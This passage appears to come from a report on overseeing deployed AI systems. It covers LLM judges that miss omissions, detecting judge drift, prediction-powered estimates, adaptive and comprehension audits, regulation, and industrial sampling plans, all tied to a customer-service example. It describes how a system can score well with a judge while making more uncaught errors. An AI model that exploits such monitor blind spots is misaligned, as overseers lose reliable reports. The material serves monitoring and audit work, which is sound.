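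These are large gains from a very low base, and the judges still missed most omissions. Judges from a second model family were also much worse at omissions, although one flagged about 20% of incomplete notes with few false alarms. Fox works for Composo, which sells AI evaluation, but the benchmark and prompts are public, so others can check the result.

People overlook omissions as well. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. But the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes, so having people review a sample at least has a chance of revealing what an AI judge systematically misses.

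The returns mistake is a false statement, the kind of error that judges find most easily, provided the judge has the new policy. A reply that leaves out the returns deadline is harder for a judge to catch. The company could give the judge a list of what each type of reply must contain, such as the deadline and who pays the postage. But even with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, this check would wrongly flag about 1,300 replies a week, more than the existing queue.

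### The same notes under a different instruction

In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, a new instruction raised the share of suspected errors that a judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The audit also compared different models. The scribes wrote 565 notes on the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted. A model searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each of the 5,898 that seemed important enough. The panel confirmed 618, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one confirmed error.

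The researchers then took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and changed the standard of review. Under the strict instruction, the judge was to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to, while under the lenient one it was to keep any candidate a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

| Judge | Instruction | Candidates confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
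|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The number of notes flagged depended on the model as well as the instruction. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5.

Neither standard gives the true error rate. Two clinicians reviewed 13 important candidates that the strict panel had rejected and judged all of them to be genuine errors. That suggests the panel was too strict, but the clinicians accepted 45 of all 46 items they reviewed, so they may have been inclined to agree with any flag.

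A judge's error rate therefore means little without its exact instruction and model version. A company can still use the rate to follow a trend if it keeps both the same. If it has to change one, it should score the same few hundred replies with the old and new judge to measure how much of any jump comes from the change.

Newer models don't remove the need for this. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the answers fixed and replaced only the judge. Successive releases of MiniMax's model, from M2 to M2.7, did not reliably improve on any of four datasets. On one dataset, the latest release changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers it was comparing. Outside medicine, Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models and found that some systematically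 graded coding agents' failures more severely than others did.

Asking the same judge several times adds little when its errors are highly correlated. In Yang and colleagues' tests, one small model's errors had a correlation of about 0.95 across repeated votes, and its accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. The design effect for clustered samples explains the small gain, because five votes with a correlation of 0.95 carry only as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.95), or about 1.04, independent votes.

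### Correcting the judge with a small sample

A judge with known flaws can still make a human sample go further. The method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 and on which Zhang and colleagues built their monitoring test. The judge scores all N approved replies, and people read a random sample of n without seeing the judge's verdicts. Let f be 1 if the judge marks a reply as wrong and 0 if not, and let y be the same for the human reader. The estimated error rate is

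(average of f over all N) + (average of y − f over the sample of n)

The second part corrects the first for the judge's bias.

Suppose that at week 26 the judge catches 80% of the 700 missed errors and wrongly marks 1% of the correct replies. It marks 560 + 483 = 1,043 replies, or 2.13%. People read 733 replies and find 10 errors. The judge marked 8 of these 10, along with 7 correct replies. The correction is (10 − 15)/733, or −0.68 percentage points, and the estimate is

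2.13% − 0.68% = 1.45%, or about 710 missed errors

which is close to the true 700. The Rogan–Gladen correction could also adjust the judge's rate, but it needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which may be out of date. Here the sample provides a fresh correction every week. If a new kind of error gets past the judge, it turns up in the sample as often as it occurs, and the estimate stays unbiased. The correction is only as good as the human verdicts, however, so errors that the readers miss stay out of the estimate.

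The judge saves reading only if it disagrees with people less often than errors occur. Without a judge, the variance of the estimate is about p/n when errors are rare, where p is the error rate. With one, it is about d/n, where d is the share of replies on which the judge and the reader disagree. At week 26, d is slightly smaller than p (1.27% vs. 1.43%), so the judge helps a little. At the start, d is larger than p (1.08% vs. 0.41%) because false alarms far outnumber errors, so using the judge would make the estimate less precise.

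The solution is to give the judge less weight. If λ is a number between 0 and 1, the estimate becomes

(average of y over the sample) + λ × (average of f over all N − average of f over the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best value of λ is the covariance of y and f divided by the variance of f. It reduces the number of human verdicts needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between y and f. The table shows how many replies people would have to read without a judge to get the same precision as reading 733 with one. Every judge in the table catches 80% of errors.

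| Judge | Start | Week 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms, full weight | 280 | 815 |
| 1% false alarms, best weight | 910 | 1,270 |
| 0.1% false alarms, full weight | 1,640 | 2,690 |

When errors are this rare, a judge saves a lot of reading only if it raises very few false alarms. The savings are larger for measures that vary more, such as a helpfulness score. The company also has to estimate λ from the sample, which reduces the gain slightly. If the sample contains only two or three disagreements, the usual confidence interval is unreliable, for the same reason it is unreliable with only a handful of errors.

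### Has the system changed, or the judge?

If a judge's scores drop, the replies may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter. A supplier can update the model behind the judge without telling anyone. A team that mistakes one cause for the other may withdraw a good system or ignore a real decline.

A reference set can help. People label a fixed collection of cases once, and the judge scores it again at intervals. The cases never change, so if the scores move by more than chance, the judge has changed. Li's method turns this into an anytime-valid test:

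1. Before monitoring begins, the judge scores the whole reference set, and software records the average gap between its scores and the human ones.
2. After every five live outputs, the current judge scores one reference case again, drawn at random.
3. One betting test watches the gap on the reference cases, while another watches for a drop in the quality of live outputs.
4. If the reference alarm goes off first, or within a set number of outputs after the live alarm, the verdict is that the judge has changed. If only the live alarm goes off, or the reference alarm comes later than that, the verdict is that the system has changed.

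For scores between 0 and 1, the gap is g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2. With g₀ as the average gap at the beginning and b as the size of the bet, each reference case multiplies the stake by

1 + b × (g₀ − g)

The stake grows if the judge has become harsher. A second bet with the sign reversed grows if it has become more lenient.

Li tested the method on simulated streams built from two public collections of human-rated text, one of AI answers and one of summaries. Each stream had 1,200 items, with the change at item 300. When a newer model replaced the judge and scored slightly more generously, the method detected this in all 60 runs with answers and 50 of 60 with summaries, and never attributed the change to the system. Li notes that this was partly an easy test because the live monitor looks only for falling scores. A stricter prompt for the judge was a harder test because it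 made good outputs look worse. When the method waited 300 items for the reference alarm, it attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs with answers and in all 120 with summaries.

In half of those 120 runs, the system had also got worse. Li still counts "judge" as the right verdict there because a changed judge can't give reliable evidence about the system. A company that gets this verdict should therefore repair the judge and then recheck the system, rather than assume the replies are fine.

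The method also needs a large enough reference set and frequent enough checks. These results used 200 cases. With 50 cases and one check for every 20 outputs, the live alarm usually went off long before the reference alarm, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. The usual alternative is a significance test on a rolling window, repeated after every new score. It gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams of answers in which nothing changed.

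One check for every five approved replies comes to 9,800 checks a week, which would cost about $15 at Li's prices. Labelling the 200 cases costs more, but people do it only once unless the standard changes.

The standard does change in the running example. If the company labelled its reference set under the old policy, the labels treat a 30-day returns period as correct. A judge given the new policy would start to disagree with those labels and appear to have drifted. If the judge still had the old policy, it would agree with every label while passing 500 wrong replies a week. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend combining fixed cases with clinicians' review of fresh ones. Together, the three measures narrow down the cause.

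| Judge's scores on the reference set | Judge's error rate on live replies | Human error rate on fresh replies | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Rises | Rises | The system has got worse |
| Harsher | Rises | Steady | The judge has become stricter |
| More lenient | Falls | Steady | The judge has become more lenient |
| Steady | Steady | Rises | The system makes errors that the judge misses |

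The last row is the running example, and only the human sample reveals it.

### When the judge picks the winner

Teams also use judges to choose between versions of a system, which favours whatever errors the judge misses.

Suppose the company wants to replace its prompt. The judge catches 90% of false statements and 5% of omissions.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| False statements a week | 300 | 150 |
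| Omissions a week | 200 | 600 |
| Errors the judge finds | 280 | 165 |
| Actual errors | 500 | 750 |

The new prompt produces shorter replies, which contain fewer false statements because they make fewer statements overall. The judge's error count falls by 41% while the actual number rises by half. The more versions the company tries, the more likely it is to find one that scores well for this reason.

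Abou Mrad and colleagues cite several studies in which the outcome depended on the judge. In one, a new prompt for medical models reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge, but by only 13.1 according to a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. In another study, a model trained on a judge's written criteria scored higher with judges that used such criteria, but judges without them rated its answers as less factually correct.

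Picking the best of many versions also favors lucky ones. When Fox and colleagues let software rewrite the prompt for one of their omission checkers, the winning prompt scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to choose it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 others that the software had never used.

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the new version directly with the old one on a set of cases kept out of development. The assessors should not know which version wrote which output or how the judge scored it, and the team should decide in advance what counts as good enough. For the replies, staff could read a few hundred answers from each prompt to the same customer questions and check each one against a list of what it must contain. Once the team starts revising its prompts in response to the results, those cases have become part of development, and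 the team needs new ones for the next decision.

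## What do scheduled deep audits add, and who requires them?

In a deep audit, people who don't run the AI system examine what the weekly routine relies on, including the definition of an error and the list of policies that readers of the weekly sample use. If either is wrong, the readers can miss the same errors every week.

### Beyond the weekly error rate

The weekly reader spends about two minutes on each reply. An auditor who spends 20 minutes can rebuild the whole case, including the customer's order, earlier messages, the policy in force that day and what happened afterwards. Suppose a reply says that a jacket is machine-washable, and the product page agrees. The weekly reader passes it, but the auditor also looks up the manufacturer's care instructions and finds that the product page is wrong.

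Auditors can test the flagging rules on errors the company already knows about. If staff read 300 approved replies a week and notice every error, they will find about 73 errors over the 26 weeks of the decline, some 41 of them about returns. The rules flagged none of these, and the auditors can check how close the replies scored to the threshold for a flag. If most scored just below it, a lower threshold would catch them but also raise more false alarms. If most scored far below it, the company needs a new rule.

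Auditors should check the definition of an error just as carefully. Readers who often disagree about omissions may have agreed to stop counting them, which would make a system that leaves things out appear to do well. Auditors can regrade a few hundred replies from old samples under a wider definition to see how much the error rate changes.

A weekly sample can easily miss errors that affect a small group of customers. Suppose 1% of approved replies, or 490 a week, are in Polish, and one in ten of these is wrong. The 49 errors add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall missed-error rate, and a weekly sample of 300 contains about three Polish replies. An auditor who reads 100 Polish replies can expect to find ten errors.

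Auditors also read the company's records. They can compare the dates of errors with the dates of model updates, prompt edits and policy changes. For each past alarm, they can check who investigated it, what that person found and whether the fix worked, because even a timely alarm from a trend chart does no good if nobody follows it up.

### One audit, from scope to remedy

Suppose the company holds its first audit in week 26, with two auditors from other departments. They first write down two questions: whether approved replies state the company's terms correctly, and whether the existing checks would reveal it if they didn't. They also decide what counts as an error before they open the log, because it is tempting to be lenient after finding that a colleague is responsible for the errors.

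They randomly draw 100 of the latest week's approved replies, 40 about returns and refunds and 60 about everything else, and rebuild each case. This takes about 33 hours. At week 26's error rates, they can expect about four errors in the returns group and probably none in the other. Suppose they find four, and each is a promise of 30 days for returns.

The change log shows that the company moved its products to the 14-day period in stages over six months, which is why the mistake grew slowly. The legal department updated the website at each stage, but the mistake arose because nobody updated the reference document that the AI system uses.

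Next, the auditors look at how staff handled alarms. The CUSUM chart signalled in week 14. According to the record, a supervisor read the three errors in that week's sample, wrote to the three customers and closed the alarm without noting a cause. From week 15 to week 26, the system sent about 4,700 more replies with the wrong returns period.

The auditors test a remedy before recommending it. They run a new rule on the latest week's log to flag every reply that mentions a 30-day return. It catches all 500 errors and, say, 40 correct replies about products still on the old terms. Because the rule would lengthen the queue by about half, they recommend it only until the company fixes the cause.

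Their draft report goes first to the team that runs the system, which can correct facts but can't change the conclusions. Each finding then gets a named owner and a deadline. One person has to update the reference document, and another has to contact the customers who received the roughly 6,750 wrong replies sent since the decline began. The supervisor's manager has to change the procedure so that nobody can close an alarm without recording a cause.

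Finally, the auditors check the repair themselves by reading 60 new replies about returns, which takes two hours. If the repair had removed only half of the wrong returns periods, the sample would have a 96% chance of containing at least one wrong period.

Real audits are seldom this tidy. Four errors may have four different causes, and the change log may be missing the entry that matters.

### Searching for the weakest group

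The auditors in the example looked at returns because earlier samples had contained errors about them. Without such a lead, auditors have to search, and there are far too many possible groups to sample them all. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that uses the results so far to choose each new case.

Ordinary significance tests don't allow this, so the method uses a betting game, like the anytime-valid test for trends. In the experiments, a failure is a group that makes up at least 5% of inputs and in which the system's accuracy is below a set threshold. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and repeats these steps:

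1. The auditor picks a group that looks weak and draws a case from it at random.
2. Someone judges whether the AI system handled the case correctly.
3. Software multiplies the stake by a ratio: how likely that verdict is if the group is weak, divided by how likely it is if the group is exactly at the threshold.
4. If the stake reaches 20, the auditor reports a failure. When no weak group exists, the chance of ever getting this far is at most 5%.

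The company might tolerate an error rate of 2% in any group of customer replies, and the auditor might bet that the rate is 10%. Each wrong reply then multiplies the stake by 0.10/0.02 = 5, and each correct one by 0.90/0.98 ≈ 0.918. Three errors in 24 replies raise the stake to about 21 times its starting value. Among the returns replies, 10.6% of which are wrong at week 26, the auditor would need about 40 replies on average. Only 1.4% of all approved replies are wrong, so if the auditor sampled from all of them, the stake would tend to shrink however many replies the auditor read.

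In a second game, which starts after a set number of cases (40 in the main experiments), the auditor also makes the opposite bet, that the chosen groups are fine. If this stake reaches 20 first, the system passes the audit. Passing it sooner would be a guess, because the auditor might be about to find the weak group. Zhou and colleagues prove that before this point, no test with a 5% error limit can have more than a 5% chance of correctly passing a system.

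In the experiments, software acted as the auditor. It converted each question into a list of numbers that reflects the question's meaning, and after every verdict it retrained small neural networks to predict where the AI system would fail. It then drew the next case from the 5% where it predicted the system would do worst. If no group of that size looked bad enough, it explored cases where the system might plausibly be doing badly. The most successful version also learned from the results how high a failure rate to bet on. It spread its stake over many possible starting points, because an auditor needs time to find a weak group.

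### A simulated fault in chemistry

The main test used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. Zhou and colleagues simulated an AI system's performance rather than testing a real one, assigning each combination of subject and difficulty a chance of a correct answer. In biology and physics, that chance was always at least 85%, the threshold for a failure. In chemistry, the chance depended on the size of the simulated fault.

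| Simulated fault | Accuracy in chemistry |
|---|---|
| Large | 25% to 40% |
| Medium | 50% to 75% |
| Small | 60% to 77% |
| None | 92% to 96% |

The auditor could check up to 250 answers and didn't know which subject a question belonged to. Zhou and colleagues ran each version 100 times and compared the adaptive auditor with two fixed plans, one that sampled evenly across the known groups and one that followed a prediction model trained beforehand on 30 extra questions. The adaptive auditor substantially outperformed both. An auditor who knew from the start where the fault was could detect it with as few as 15 to 25 answers, so an expert's hunch about where to look can greatly reduce the reading needed.

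Chemistry supplied 187 of the 448 questions, so the weak group was far larger than the 5% minimum. A fault confined to a small group would be harder to find than the one in this test.

A second test used a real system in which a language model extracts information about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from hospital notes. People had already checked its work in 28 categories for each of 81 notes. The model agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but only 58% on whether a patient was a high priority. The adaptive auditor was given no information about which categories were weak, but it came to sample the least accurate ones most often. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84.

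Passing such an audit proves much less than failing one. In the GPQA test, systems with a fault in chemistry often passed under the fixed plans. The calculations correctly showed that these systems had passed, but the audits were poor at finding faults. A pass shows that a system has no weak group only if the auditor's strategy is certain to find one eventually and the audit is long enough. Zhou and colleagues warn against broad claims after a weak audit and cite the concern that badly designed tests can amount to "security theater".

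A pass also doesn't cover groups below the minimum size. Polish replies make up 1% of the total, so an audit with a 5% minimum could pass the system even if one in ten Polish replies was wrong. If there are no real questions yet and the auditor has to generate them, the result applies only to the generated questions, which may differ from what customers ask. Because an adaptive auditor looks for errors, its cases can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, so the company still needs the weekly random sample.

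### Do the people in charge understand the system?

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits for laboratories where AI does much of the research. These audits test people, whereas the checks described so far examine outputs, rules and records.

Auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the way a model is trained. They study its code, results and history without telling the researchers responsible, then call them to a meeting at short notice, perhaps for 90 minutes. The researchers have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, without getting answers from an AI system. They don't have to explain a model's inner workings any better than the rest of the field can. At least one person has to be able to answer for each important aspect of the work, but no one has to know everything.

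The auditors look for evidence that the researchers understood the work when they approved it, since people can cram for a meeting. If the team fails, the laboratory has to pause every release that depends on the work until the auditors verify a fix. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything. The team can appeal to a review board, and individuals should face no punishment.

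Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits it takes to find at least one failure, using the same detection formula as for a random sample of replies. In that formula, the failure rate is now the share of work that would fail if audited.

| Failure rate | 50% chance of detection | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

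They consider 17 audits a quarter a modest budget. At lower failure rates, they suggest choosing some of the work to audit by warning signs, such as a drop in human review. They also want some audits to remain random so that the results can show a trend.

The table's figures depend on three assumptions: auditors choose the work at random, failures are independent of one another, and auditors recognise every failure. Independence is doubtful because the same people often work on several projects. In the extreme case where a quarter of the teams fail every audit and the others pass every one, 17 audits covering only five teams would have a 76% chance of finding a failure, instead of 99%. If auditors recognised only half of failures, 17 audits would have a 90% chance of finding one. Even if they recognised every failure, 17 passes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of up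 to 16%.

Comprehension audits are an untested proposal. Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading criteria as immature, and their two worked examples are fictional cases that an AI model drafted and the researchers edited. They propose a three-month trial of 22 audits at a leading laboratory, which they expect to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They acknowledge that a trial without failures could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the audit can't tell when they don't.

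Bodkin and colleagues also discuss several objections. Auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access may avoid bad findings, and there are few large laboratories to work for. Competition could push laboratories to weaken the audits. Staff could become scapegoats for systems that nobody fully controls. Independent oversight of the auditors and a ban on retaliation would reduce these risks, but only a trial could show by how much. In favor of audits, they cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and deferred less to automation. The prospect of an audit might therefore improve understanding even in teams that are never audited.

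A customer service company could borrow the idea at much lower cost. An auditor could ask the person in charge of the flagging rules to explain, without preparation, what each rule catches, why the threshold was chosen, and which recent policy changes could cause errors that no rule would flag. If that person had been unable to answer the last question, the company would have had a warning about the returns policy months before week 26.

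### Fixed dates, changes and surprises

A scheduled audit takes place even if nobody suspects a problem, so it is well suited to catching a slow decline. The interval between audits matters because a growing fault does most of its damage late. In the running example, the system has sent about 1,750 replies with the wrong returns period by week 13 and 6,750 by week 26. But people can prepare for an audit when they know its date.

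Audits can also follow changes such as a new model, a reworded prompt, a different flagging threshold or a new company policy. This suits faults that begin on a particular day, as most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's did, but it depends on someone recording the change and seeing that it matters. The returns policy changed outside the AI system, and a list of audit triggers written by the system's engineers could easily have left it out.

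The performance of a generative AI system may drift even when there is no design change to record. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out this gap in the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) quality rules for medical devices, under which a design change triggers a new round of verification after a device is on sale.

Unannounced audits show how people work on an ordinary day. Surprise matters more for interviews and for checks of procedures, such as how staff handle alarms, than for checks of outputs, because last week's 49,000 approved replies are already in the log and nobody can improve them before the auditors arrive. Unannounced audits also interrupt people's work, and the person who can answer the auditors' questions may be on holiday.

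An organisation can combine all three by setting a maximum interval between audits, adding an audit after any major change, and letting the auditors choose, without notice, which weeks of the log to read and whom to interview.

### Duties to monitor and duties to sample

A duty to monitor an AI system is much weaker than a duty to read a random sample of its outputs. The company in the running example could fulfil a duty to monitor by tracking complaints and the number of flags, and still miss the decline. A duty to sample requires people to read outputs chosen in a specified way, as in the US rule that laboratories must reread at least 10% of negative cervical smears, including some drawn at random.

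The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how each system performs throughout its life. Organisations that use such a system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary customer service. Providers must also design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, but Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify how well they must understand this. The Act also doesn't set a number or share of outputs that anyone must read.

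The Act as passed in 2024 applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone relying on these duties should check which date now applies to the system concerned.

US banks have long had detailed guidance on checking their models, which three federal regulators revised in 2026. According to Bodkin and colleagues, who quote the text, the new version excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving." Those are the systems most relevant to review by exception. A bank may still apply the same methods to a language model that writes to its customers, but the guidance doesn't call for it.

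The FDA's final guidance on changes to AI medical devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a manufacturer describe in advance its planned changes, how it will test them and what effects it expects. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each. This helps with deliberate changes but does little about unplanned drift.

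In September 2025 the FDA also asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, as Malek describes in *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency went further in August 2026 with *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which, according to Lenz, includes periodic benchmark tests, monitoring for declining performance and "sample-based clinician review" among possible approaches.

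That last phrase comes close to a duty to sample, but it is not binding. FDA describes the paper as a basis for discussion and says it is neither draft nor final guidance. FDA took comments until 19 October 2026. Lenz reports that FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. FDA has suggested this exchange before but, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to make it. The monitoring might also require new legal powers.

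### Audits of the largest developers

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Incident reports cover harm that somebody has already noticed, so they can't replace audits that look for unnoticed problems.

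SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have also made voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The original text set no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists deadlines that the six companies have since accepted.

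| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is complying |

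Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor in December, long before anyone learns what the auditor finds.

How much an auditor can find depends on access. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. They also describe a published scale of four assurance levels for audits of frontier developers. From the second level up, auditors spend months inside the company and interview staff about how its processes work in practice.

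Certification is usually a narrower check. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues describe this certification as an audit of whether management processes exist. In principle, a company could have a well-documented quality-monitoring process that never involves reading an approved output.

Most organisations that review AI outputs by exception are not frontier developers, device manufacturers or banks. Probably none of these rules and promises would require the company in the running example to read any of its 49,000 approved replies. Consumer law might still hold it to the 30 days it promised in those replies.

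## How much checking is enough, and when should it change?

Organisations often set human review as a percentage of output and lower that percentage as output grows. *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, by Matthew Arthurs in Insurance Thought Leadership, gives the example of an insurer whose AI raises output from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000, while the share that people review drops from 10% to 5%. The insurer can now estimate its error rate more precisely, because weekly reviews have risen from 100 to 250, but Arthurs is right that each decision gets less oversight.

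For a random sample of n replies out of N, with an error rate of p, the typical error in the estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n × (1 − n/N))

N appears only in the last factor, which is close to 1 unless the sample is a large part of the whole. At the running example's week 26 error rate, a sample of 300 is typically off by 0.66 percentage points when drawn from 4,900 replies, 0.68 from 49,000 and 0.69 from 490,000.

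If the company sent ten times as many replies and still read 300, an alarm would take just as many weeks, but ten times as many customers would have received a wrong answer by then, so it may be worth paying for more reading. A fixed percentage also works badly for small groups, since 1% of the 490 weekly replies in Polish is about five.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds very little guidance on how much human review to keep, and proposes calculating the number of reviews from the precision needed, as in a clinical trial. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, lists how often to monitor among the open questions. Factories have worked on the same problem since the 1940s.

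### Dodge's plan for the production line

In 1943 the American statistician Harold Dodge published a plan in which the amount of inspection depends on what the inspectors find. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the two steps:

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are sound.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f, chosen at random. As soon as one of these is defective, go back to step 1.

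Inspectors replace every defective item they find with a sound one. If a share p of items is defective, step 1 lasts for (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i) items on average, and step 2 for 1/(fp). Inspectors see all the items in step 1 and a fraction f of those in step 2, so the average fraction inspected is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

and the share of items that leave the factory defective is p(1 − F).

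Suppose the company applies the plan to its approved replies and holds each one until the plan releases it. For about 7,000 replies a day and an outgoing error rate of at most about 1.2%, the tables in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011) give f = 1/25 and i = 134.

| Error rate before reading | Share read | Replies read a week | Error rate afterwards |
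|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41% (start) | 6.7% | 3,290 | 0.38% |
| 1.43% (week 26) | 22% | 10,900 | 1.11% |
| 1.95% | 37% | 18,000 | 1.23% |
| 4% | 91% | 44,500 | 0.37% |

As the system gets worse, the outgoing error rate peaks and then falls, because a very bad system keeps the readers in step 1, where they correct every error. The plan adjusts to p even if nobody knows it in advance.

For these replies, though, the plan takes 110 hours of reading a week even at the start, more than three times as long as the flagged queue, and it removes only 13 of the 200 missed errors. It would also send the team back to full inspection about eight times a week at the start and 23 times a week by week 26. Hryniewicz calls this rule, under which a single defect triggers full inspection, the plan's weakest point. A later version, CSP-2, returns to full inspection only if a second defect is found soon after the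 first, usually within the next i sampled items. Other plans use a CUSUM to decide when to switch, or use several levels of sampling, with less inspection at each level as good results continue.

### Which assumptions AI outputs break

Dodge's limit of 1.2% holds if each item has the same chance of being defective, independently of the others. AI errors arrive in clusters, and often start on the day someone changes something. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but a different one. It is

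(1/f − 1) / (1/f + i)

which comes to 24/159, or 15%, for the company's plan. The worst case needs what Hryniewicz, following an earlier paper, describes as an "evil demon". The demon makes 134 perfect replies while the readers check everything, then makes every reply wrong until the readers happen to draw one, which takes 25 replies on average. No customer service system behaves like this, so 15% is far too pessimistic. It does show how much of the original guarantee came from assuming stability.

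The plan also assumes that inspectors notice every defect. If readers notice only half the errors at week 26, they spend less time in step 1 and read only 10% of the replies. The outgoing error rate is then 1.36%, above the limit the plan was supposed to guarantee.

The third assumption is that someone corrects the defects before they reach a customer. If replies go out at once and people read them afterwards, customers experience an error rate of p, however many replies the company reads. Full inspection therefore requires holding each reply until someone has read it. Reading a day's 7,000 replies takes 233 hours, the work of about 30 people, so ASTM allows the plan only where enough staff are available to start full inspection quickly.

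Two other parts of the standard would also work well for AI. Inspectors must return to full inspection after a significant change in materials or methods, even if they have found no defects. The company would therefore read more after a model update, a reworded prompt or a new returns policy. During full inspection, a second inspector rechecks a sample of the items the first has passed. If the second inspector finds a defect, the count of sound items restarts from zero.

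### Switching rules

When goods arrive in batches, inspectors use standards to adjust how much they check from one batch to the next. They examine a random sample from each batch and reject the batch if the sample contains too many defects. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) sets out when to make the test stricter or more lenient.

| Change | Condition |
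|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two of the last five batches, or fewer, fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | Ten batches in a row pass, with few defects in total and steady production |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened to stopped | Five batches fail under tightened inspection |

After a stop, inspection can resume only once someone has fixed the cause. By design, reduced checking starts only after ten good batches but ends after a single bad one.

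Vandenbemden, in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, traces the current international standard back to this military one. The new edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), adds another reward for producers with a good record by letting inspectors skip some batches. Inspectors choose these batches at random, and both the producer and the product have to qualify first.

People who build AI systems sometimes use a simpler rule. For *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), a language model screened computer-written legal problems, and people with legal training reviewed the ones it flagged and a few that it approved. In a final audit, they checked 50 random problems from each dataset, and any error led to a full recheck of that dataset. A dataset in which 1% of problems are wrong would still pass this audit 61% of the time.

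### Does a clean record earn less checking?

There is a good economic argument for checking less when a system performs well. Let c be the cost of inspecting an item, r the cost of correcting a defect, and s the cost of letting one through. If the process is stable, Hryniewicz explains, the cheapest policy is to inspect either everything or nothing. The dividing line is the break-even error rate

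c / (s − r)

Suppose a reply costs $1 to read, an error costs $5 to correct before the reply goes out, and a wrong reply that goes out costs the company $105. Reading every approved reply then breaks even when 1% of them are wrong. It would cost more than it saves at the start, when 0.41% are wrong, but would be worth it at week 26, when 1.43% are wrong.

On this view, catching errors is a minor benefit of a random sample. The main benefit is learning which side of the line the company is on, and that information goes out of date. A year of excellent samples shows that the system was good last year. If the returns policy changes in January, December's samples contain no evidence of how the system handles the new policy.

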